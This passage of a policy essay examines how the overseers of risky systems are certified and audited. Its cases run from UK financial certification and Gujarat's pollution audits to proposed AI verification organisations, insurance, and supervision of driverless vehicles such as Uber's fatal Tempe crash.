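The PRA's *CP18/25* (2025) says the regime is widely regarded as having improved the safety and soundness of UK firms, and that other countries have copied it. But the PRA helps run the regime, and its praise doesn't separate the effect of certification from that of the rules for senior managers.

Firms are much less keen on certification. The Treasury asked in July 2025 whether to remove it from the law, and a significant majority of respondents said yes. Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of individual assessments a year, which took up the time of managers, HR and compliance staff. Several respondents considered the certificate a formality that offered little assurance beyond what firms already documented.

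The Treasury received only 58 responses, and most of the respondents it names are financial firms or their trade bodies. Of the 54 entries on its list, only the Financial Services Consumer Panel exists to represent consumers. Firms would save money if the duty were abolished, so their complaints about cost deserve some scepticism. Their admission that the certificate is a formality is more credible because it reflects badly on them. They ran the assessments and could legally have made them more demanding.

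A small minority of respondents defended certification. They argued that it reinforces accountability below the senior managers, and some worried that standards would become inconsistent without it, particularly at smaller firms.

The Treasury's discussion of certification gives no figures for refusals. Even a low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that firms hire well, that they certify almost anyone, or that they move or dismiss weak staff before the annual decision. As with reactor operators, an outside re-test of a sample of staff would be more informative.

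Regulators can hold senior managers personally liable. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and the failures that followed affected a large share of its 5.2 million customers. Five years later, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its IT supplier properly. The case followed an obvious failure and did not concern the certification of an unfit employee.

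Having regulators approve everyone would also have drawbacks. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), a peer who worked for a regulated firm cited a survey by the London Market Group, which represents the London insurance market. Nearly nine in ten firms in the survey complained that slow approval of senior managers badly affected their operations. The FCA reports that it decided 94.7 percent of applications within two months. Another peer pointed out that the FCA can stop the clock while it waits for information, which may explain part of the disagreement.

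### The plan to abolish the certificate

In April 2026, the government decided to go ahead with removing certification from the Act. That month the regulators also made smaller changes, including removing overlapping certificates, which Vixio estimates cut the number of certified roles by about 15 percent. *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), by the industry lobby group TheCityUK, had objected that this would not cut the cost of certification by 15 percent. That seems right, since a firm can often use one assessment for two certificates.

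The larger proposals followed on 22 October 2026. Firms would no longer have to issue certificates, but they would still have to check that relevant employees are competent and suitable. Firms would notify the regulators of some senior manager appointments instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers warned that this second change could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

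The FCA estimates that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of what they spend complying with the regime. That is around £1,650 per certified person, though some of the saving comes from the changes for senior managers. If a reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, a 200-case test that takes 33 hours would cost about £1,000. Firms might therefore get more for their money by testing a smaller group of people properly than by filling in forms about everyone. The FCA acknowledges that its proposals could raise risk, because regulators may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

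None of this had taken effect by early December 2026, so firms still had to certify staff. The bill that would remove the duty had reached committee stage in the House of Commons (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and wants them to take effect in the second half, if Parliament passes the bill. The Lloyd's Market Association, an insurance trade body that also answered the Treasury's consultation, wants the changes sooner (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026).

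### What liability can do without independence

A firm that certifies its own staff isn't independent, since it needs people in those roles and has to pay for replacements. Personal liability is supposed to make up for this by giving one manager a reason to resist. If a sales director wants an unfit adviser certified, the manager responsible for certification can refuse on the grounds that they could be fined and lose their career.

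Liability also gives the manager a reason to use the firm's inside knowledge, which an outside examiner may never see. But the manager has to show that they took reasonable steps, and the easiest way to do that is to keep a complete set of forms. This may be partly why certification turned into so much paperwork. A manager who has a signed appraisal for every employee is fairly safe, even if none of the appraisals measured the relevant skill.

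Liability works best when people notice failures and can trace them to a decision. The failure at TSB was obvious almost immediately, but poor oversight of an AI system can go unnoticed for years.

### A lender certifies its credit reviewers

Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 10,000 loan applications a year, and 500 of those applicants would have repaid. Employees review every refusal and can reverse it. The current list of certified roles probably wouldn't cover these reviewers, but the lender certifies them by the same procedure anyway, and its head of lending signs their certificates and is liable for them.

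A lender finds out about a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but it never learns that an applicant it wrongly refused would have repaid. The head of lending therefore hears about reviewers who approve too many people but rarely about reviewers who let wrong refusals stand.

Complaints don't help much. Suppose that 2 percent of refused applicants complain, whether or not the refusal was right, and that the reviewers never reverse a correct refusal:

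| | Reviewers catch 80% of wrong refusals | Reviewers catch 30% of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that stand | 100 | 350 |
| Complaints about wrong refusals | 2 | 7 |
| Complaints about correct refusals | 190 | 190 |
| Total complaints | 192 | 197 |

The weaker reviewers leave 250 more people without a loan they should have had, but the lender receives only five more complaints. The number of complaints could easily vary by more than that from year to year by chance. An inspector who looked at complaints would have no reason to suspect the head of lending, and a larger fine wouldn't change much if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

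A regulator with the right data might detect discrimination if the wrong refusals fell mostly on one ethnic group or one part of a city. Errors spread evenly across applicants would be much harder to find.

Liability might even discourage the head of lending from looking for problems. The 2013 commission observed that senior bankers knew they wouldn't be punished for what they couldn't see. Banks under the EU AI Act already have a reason not to test their overseers, and personal liability could strengthen that reason.

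A regulator could again require test scores and make the head of lending personally liable if any were missing. An inspector could check for missing scores in an afternoon, without first finding an applicant the lender had harmed.

The regulator could also have outside credit specialists re-examine 400 refusals that the reviewers had upheld. If the specialists recognised every mistake, they would find about 14 wrong refusals with the weaker reviewers and about four with the stronger ones, usually enough to tell the groups apart. If they recognised only half, they would find about seven and two, and would need a larger sample to be confident. Somebody outside the lender should choose the files, because the head of lending would be liable for the results.

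## Licensed auditors, from Gujarat's factories to AI companies

Unlike Boeing's inspectors, outside auditors don't work for the company they examine, but they usually depend on it for their fees. Researchers have used pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether a licence that the government can withdraw is enough to keep such auditors honest.

### How factories got clean reports

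Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. A team of auditors visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The auditors effectively held licences. The regulator had to recertify every team every two years, and team members needed degrees in relevant subjects. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for filing an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other factories.

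But each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator thought so little of the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

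### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
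- **Re-tests.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with its re-test:

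score = (auditor's reading − re-test reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-test readings

They then averaged the scores across pollutants. An auditor whose readings matched the re-tests would score zero, and one who understated pollution would usually score below zero. The average under the old system was −0.30.

Under that system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

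Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that firms reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits might have changed very little.

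### Which part mattered most

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the factories in the new system got all of them together. The changes probably depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with occasional re-tests. If the state assigned auditors but paid them too little, they would have to skip measurements. If it paid them well without re-testing anything, they could still take bribes on top of their pay.

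Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that one of the parts, pay for accuracy, improved reporting in the second year. Higher fees alone probably don't explain the results, because they estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

The old system already had licences, compulsory rotation and a severe penalty for false reports. But nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements, so dishonest auditors had little reason to fear the penalty, and honest ones had trouble competing on price. I expect a licensing law for AI auditors would have the same problem if it copied only the licences and penalties.

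The new system would be expensive to make permanent. The researchers paid the auditors from funds raised for the study, so a state would need a levy to replace that money. Each audit cost nearly twice what factories used to pay, not counting re-tests. Under both systems, roughly 30 percent of the factories in the study submitted no audit in a given year, a problem that better auditors can do little to fix.

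### Financial auditors

US public companies pay their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, but the supervision is stronger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put these auditors under a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. US law also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, since an auditor might overlook problems in the accounts to protect a consulting contract.

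Companies still pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

The PCAOB also inspects a selection of past audits, a little like Gujarat's re-tests. But its inspectors mostly review the auditor's work rather than auditing the company again. They can more easily tell whether the auditor collected too little evidence than whether the accounts were wrong, so the share of audits with deficiencies isn't comparable to Gujarat's 29 percent.

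Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays for an assessment can matter even in a heavily scrutinised industry. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### Independent verification organisations

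Several US lawmakers want private auditors of this kind for AI, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and has drafted model legislation for them, sets out the basic plan in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*.

Under the plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and licenses IVOs. Each IVO writes its own technical criteria for reaching those outcomes. AI companies can volunteer to have their models verified. A company that passes gets a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. The IVO can withdraw the seal if the model stops meeting the criteria, and the government can withdraw the licence of an IVO that loses its independence.

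Supporters argue that legislators know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that any rules they wrote would soon be out of date. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the federal bill on IVOs for licensing assessors instead of putting detailed standards into law. This is a sensible way to keep up with the technology, but a company that chooses its auditor may also be choosing the standard it has to meet.

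### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make IVOs compulsory for the largest AI developers. It applies to "frontier" models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still there in September.

The bill would require two kinds of audit. A large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the plan. This auditor wouldn't need a licence. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough.

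"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to check than a pollution limit. Two honest IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its benefits to medicine outweigh a small chance that it helps someone build a weapon. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an IVO was favouring its client or was just optimistic.

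A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs found to be independent of the AI industry and to have adequate methods. Each IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad report. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. This exception should encourage IVOs to report problems early, though it might also lead them to pad their reports with warnings.

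Losing the licence would be an IVO's main worry, because the bill protects it from most lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

The bill does allow something like Gujarat's re-tests, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. But it doesn't require this for a random sample, or require a different IVO to do it. An IVO that re-checks its own work has an obvious incentive to confirm its original findings.

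### California and Connecticut

California has enacted a law on IVOs, SB 813, although some commentary still says the bill failed. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 9 September, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as enacted. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the law sets its own date.

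Under one version of the bill, the state attorney general would have accredited private standard-setters, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection from some lawsuits. By January 2026, the bill had a state commission designating IVOs and charging them fees to cover the commission's costs, according to LegiList's *SB 813* (2026). Committees amended the bill again that summer, so the final law may differ from both versions.

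Connecticut will run a small trial from October 2027 to March 2031. *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to verify AI models. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk, so the state has to judge the proposed standard as well as the organisation.

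| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee as of September 2026 | Enacted, starts October 2027 |
| Who licenses IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Who chooses the IVO | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays the IVO | The developer | Typically the developer |
| What verification earns | No special protection, since assessment is compulsory | Evidence for use in some private lawsuits |
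| Who can revoke | The Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's licence | The commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval, and an IVO can suspend a model's verification |

The reward in Connecticut is modest. If an AI model gives dangerous advice and an injured user sues the developer, the developer can show the court that an IVO had verified the model against that type of harm, and the court can decide how much weight to give this. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the developer can't use the evidence if it misled the IVO, acted recklessly or failed to make corrections the IVO required. The developer also can't use the evidence against the state attorney general.

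This modest reward seems better than full protection from lawsuits, because a bad certificate does less damage. But it may also attract few developers, and the trial could end with little evidence of whether IVOs work. The state must evaluate the trial by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts.

Other states may follow. In *Chapter 426*, the Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of IVOs, due by 1 November 2026. If the study recommended using IVOs, it was also to consider licensing them.

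### Whether these laws reach overseers

Neither the FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs nor Connecticut's law requires anyone to test an overseer. Connecticut's IVOs verify models, while those under the federal bill would review a developer's safety plan, governance and risk monitoring. In the annual compliance audit, the auditor would also have to assess whether the developer had given senior staff enough power to carry out the plan, but that concerns their authority more than their competence. The bill is stricter about the qualifications of IVO staff than about those of the people who oversee the AI.

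Under one part of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack by a model counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The bill doesn't define this phrase, so a developer could assign an untrained employee to watch the model and argue that the oversight was meaningful. An IVO that disagreed would want evidence of which problems the employee could catch.

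An IVO could choose to collect such evidence. In Connecticut, for instance, an applicant could propose that a model for screening medical claims is acceptable only if trained reviewers catch 80 percent of its wrong refusals. But that evidence would still be about the model, and the IVO would have no power over the reviewers at the insurance company that later buys the model.

### A plan for auditing the whole company

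In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing AI companies as a whole. Auditors would examine a company's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. They would have access to confidential records and interview staff.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

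- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The authors recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI companies.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on what the company tells them and takes a broader view of the company's risks. The authors want the most advanced companies to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

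The levels would help people interpret an audit, because a level 1 audit could truthfully report no serious problems at a company that had hidden several. An overseer's certificate could carry a similar label to distinguish a pass based on the employer's own test records from a pass in a test the auditor ran. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An overseer's certificate should lapse in the same way.

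The proposal includes an accreditation programme for auditors, with different tiers and specialties. An "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. To protect independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

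Some of the people behind the proposal would gain from it. Its authors include staff of organisations that evaluate AI models and of the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. These ties are a good reason for the auditor of auditors to have other sources of advice, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

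### Developers that hire their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the main IVO proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO that wants to keep its clients would then have a reason to lower its standards.

The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Its annual auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result. But a developer could pay the full fee after a bad report and hire a different auditor the next year. The bill would also require rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding sources, which might limit such switching.

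The problem may be worse for AI than for company accounts, because there are so few clients. Tech Policy Press points out that many organisations that assess AI are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an IVO with three might not.

Choosing the auditor would help a developer even if every IVO were honest. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five IVOs estimate this chance independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the government assigned an IVO at random, the average estimate would be 2 percent. If the developer could predict which of the five would give the lowest estimate and hired that one, the average would be about 1.4 percent. Developers could often make a decent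 guess by reading each IVO's published reports on their competitors.

Fathom shares part of this concern. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it criticises an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire their own auditors. It would prefer government-licensed evaluators, with rules to protect their financial independence. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

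Licences and accountability would help, but Gujarat's auditors had licences too, and the state could disqualify them for false reports. It can also take a long time to identify a bad IVO from real-world outcomes when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, because an IVO could use terrible methods for ten years and still have a perfect record.

Congress could fix much of this while keeping private auditors. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay the government a registration fee. A similar fee could fund the IVOs, and the Under Secretary could assign them to developers. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations could assess a frontier developer and some would have conflicts of interest. But even a random choice between two qualified IVOs would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one.

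### Insurance instead of referees

The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is too optimistic. It also argues that insurers have commercial reasons to make their customers safer. When risks are lower, insurers can attract customers with lower premiums, and they face fewer claims once a policy is in force. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

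Suppose an insurer covers a developer against a $1 billion catastrophe and puts the chance at 1 percent a year. It needs about $10 million a year in premiums to cover the expected claims. If the true chance is 3 percent, the expected claims are $30 million a year and the insurer loses $20 million a year on average, while an IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee.

However, the insurer might not notice for a long time. If the chance of a catastrophe is 3 percent each year, there is about a 74 percent chance of none in ten years, and the policy would look like a success. The manager who sold it might have retired by the time of the first claim. A developer could also still choose its insurer, and would have a strong incentive to choose one that underestimated the risk.

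The insurer's losses also stop at the policy's limit. If a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. The developer may not have enough money to pay the rest.

Another difficulty is that insurers don't seem to want the business. Several, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked the US government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how customers govern those models or whether their safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

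Compulsory insurance might push insurers to solve this problem, or it might leave developers unable to buy cover. Insurers would probably need auditors either way. An article in Fortune (2026) notes that outsiders have no independent way to tell an AI company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones. Insurers are in much the same position unless someone can inspect the company for them.

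The two ideas fit together fairly well, because an auditor hired by the insurer would have a client who loses money when a report is too favorable. Brundage and colleagues, who also see a role for insurance, want governments to settle the insurers' requests quickly and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier AI companies.

Insurance would do less to improve the oversight of everyday decisions. Few applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses would sue, so the lender's insurer would pay few claims and have little reason to check how good the reviewers were.

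### Using Gujarat's system to test overseers

Gujarat's system would work better for testing overseers than for judging catastrophic risk. A score on a seeded-error test is a measurement, like a pollution reading, and a second examiner can repeat the test with new cases. A state could charge every organisation that uses high-risk AI a levy, assign each one an examiner at random, and pay the examiner a fixed fee. Other examiners would re-test some of the overseers, and the state would pay examiners more if their results held up.

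The state would have to change a few details to test overseers instead of chimneys. An overseer who has just taken one test may do better on the next because of practice. Scores from a short test also vary a lot by chance, so it would be unfair to cut an examiner's pay because one overseer did badly on the re-test. The state should instead look at each examiner's results across many overseers.

It should also watch for employers that prepare for the examiner's visit. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to turn on their pollution controls. An employer that knew the date of a test could send its best overseers or lighten their workload that week. The examiner should therefore choose whom to test, and plant errors in ordinary work where this is safe.

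A state could probably do all this even if the FRONTIER Act became law. The bill would stop states from imposing new audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. But according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, states could still regulate how organisations deploy and use AI.

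## Who vouches for the people supervising driverless vehicles

California requires some of the people who oversee driverless vehicles to hold a state permit, but their employers train them and certify that they are competent. The UK plans to license the operating company instead. A fatal 2018 crash in Arizona is a good test of both approaches, because the overseer had passed her employer's tests but wasn't watching the road.

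### Three different jobs

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving vehicle and takes over when it makes a mistake. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, such as which way to go around an obstruction, but the software still drives. These definitions roughly follow *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

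A safety driver may have only a few seconds to notice a hazard that the software has misjudged, often without an alarm. A remote driver has to do the same through cameras and with a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 20 feet at 45 mph and about four feet at 10 mph, the fastest that Tesla lets its remote staff drive.

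A remote assistant usually gets a request when the software can't proceed or has low confidence in how to proceed. She often has more time, because the vehicle may already have stopped, but she has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene on a screen. If she overlooks a stop sign, she may tell the vehicle to go when it should wait.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame.

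The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if doing so could reduce the force of the crash but not prevent it. Uber relied on the safety driver to act instead.

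Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. She looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

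Uber selected and trained its drivers. Candidates had to be at least 21 and have a fairly clean driving record, and Vasquez's two speeding tickets in the previous three years were within Uber's limit for applicants. The three-week training included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Candidates also had to pass a written test and a driving test. Vasquez had since completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

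Uber's supervision was much weaker. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine of them and retrained the rest. With so few checks, it had little idea how many other drivers broke it. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had examined any video of Vasquez before the crash.

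Uber had removed two other safeguards. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in each car and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph.

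Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. It found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

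The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their declining attention. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### Whether a certificate would have prevented the crash

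A certificate of competence probably wouldn't have saved Herzberg. The NTSB found that Vasquez's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. She had passed the kind of test that an outside certifier might have set, and she would probably have passed the certifier's version too, because drivers are unlikely to watch television while being tested. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying enough attention to a system that rarely fails. Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias.

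A licence the state could withdraw might have done more, but only if somebody had looked for violations. Uber's drivers already knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone. The Tempe site had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, so watching ten random minutes of video from every driver each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. If a driver was on her phone in one clip out of ten, the supervisors would have had about an 88 percent chance of catching her within 20 weeks, roughly the time between Vasquez's switch to working alone and the crash. A regulator with access to the video could have run the same checks.

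When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Either change would probably have done more to prevent the crash than a better exam, and the company controlled both.

### California's permits for individuals

California updated its rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others in stages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The California DMV applies the requirements for remote staff to both testing and commercial services.

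| | Safety driver in a test vehicle | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Driver's licence | Held for at least three years | Held for at least three years | Any valid licence |
| Rules on past violations, crashes and drink-driving | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who provides the training | The company | The company | The company |
| What the company certifies | That she completed the course and meets the driving-record rules | That she is ready for each type of driving task | That she is ready for each type of request |

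The permits therefore mostly check someone's identity and driving record. For remote staff, the company must also assess what they know about the driving system, about their tools and about when to pass a problem on. The DMV receives an outline of the course. But the rules on remote staff set no pass mark and don't involve a state examiner, so the company effectively writes the standard, runs the exam and issues the certificate.

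Certifying people separately for each type of request is a good idea, because someone who is good at guiding a car around a parked van may be bad at interpreting a police officer's hand signals.

The DMV has confirmed that it also accepts foreign driver's licences, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

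Since July 2026, companies testing driverless cars have also had to certify that remote staff will answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the draft rules relied only on the companies' own certification. It wanted regular data on how often companies met the 30-second limit, which would be much better evidence than a promise in a permit application.

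### The UK's licence for the company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers license the operators of vehicles that travel without a "user-in-charge", meaning a person on board who is in a position to take control. They can also set requirements for these operators, which could presumably cover how a company trains its remote staff and how many it has on duty.

The licensing scheme still needs detailed regulations. The government asked for evidence on operator licensing and other parts of the framework between 4 December 2025 and 5 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport opened consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*, 2025). It planned to consult again in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the framework (TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*).

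Another consultation, on safety principles, closed on 9 September. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the principles will help determine how safe a vehicle must be before it can use the roads and how the government assesses fleets' performance over time.

The government has moved faster on taxi-like services. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Companies may therefore be able to carry passengers before the operator licence exists.

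### What companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff. None of them would say how often these people intervene.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride, and the real figure could be far lower.

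About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that it has some in the Philippines. The overseas staff need a local driver's licence but not a US one. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Waymo also checks its assistants' driving and criminal records, and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition.

Among companies that gave a figure, the average one-way delay between vehicles and remote staff ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those overseas. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the car is waiting at the side of the road, but it could matter if the car is moving.

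All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB investigated a case in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

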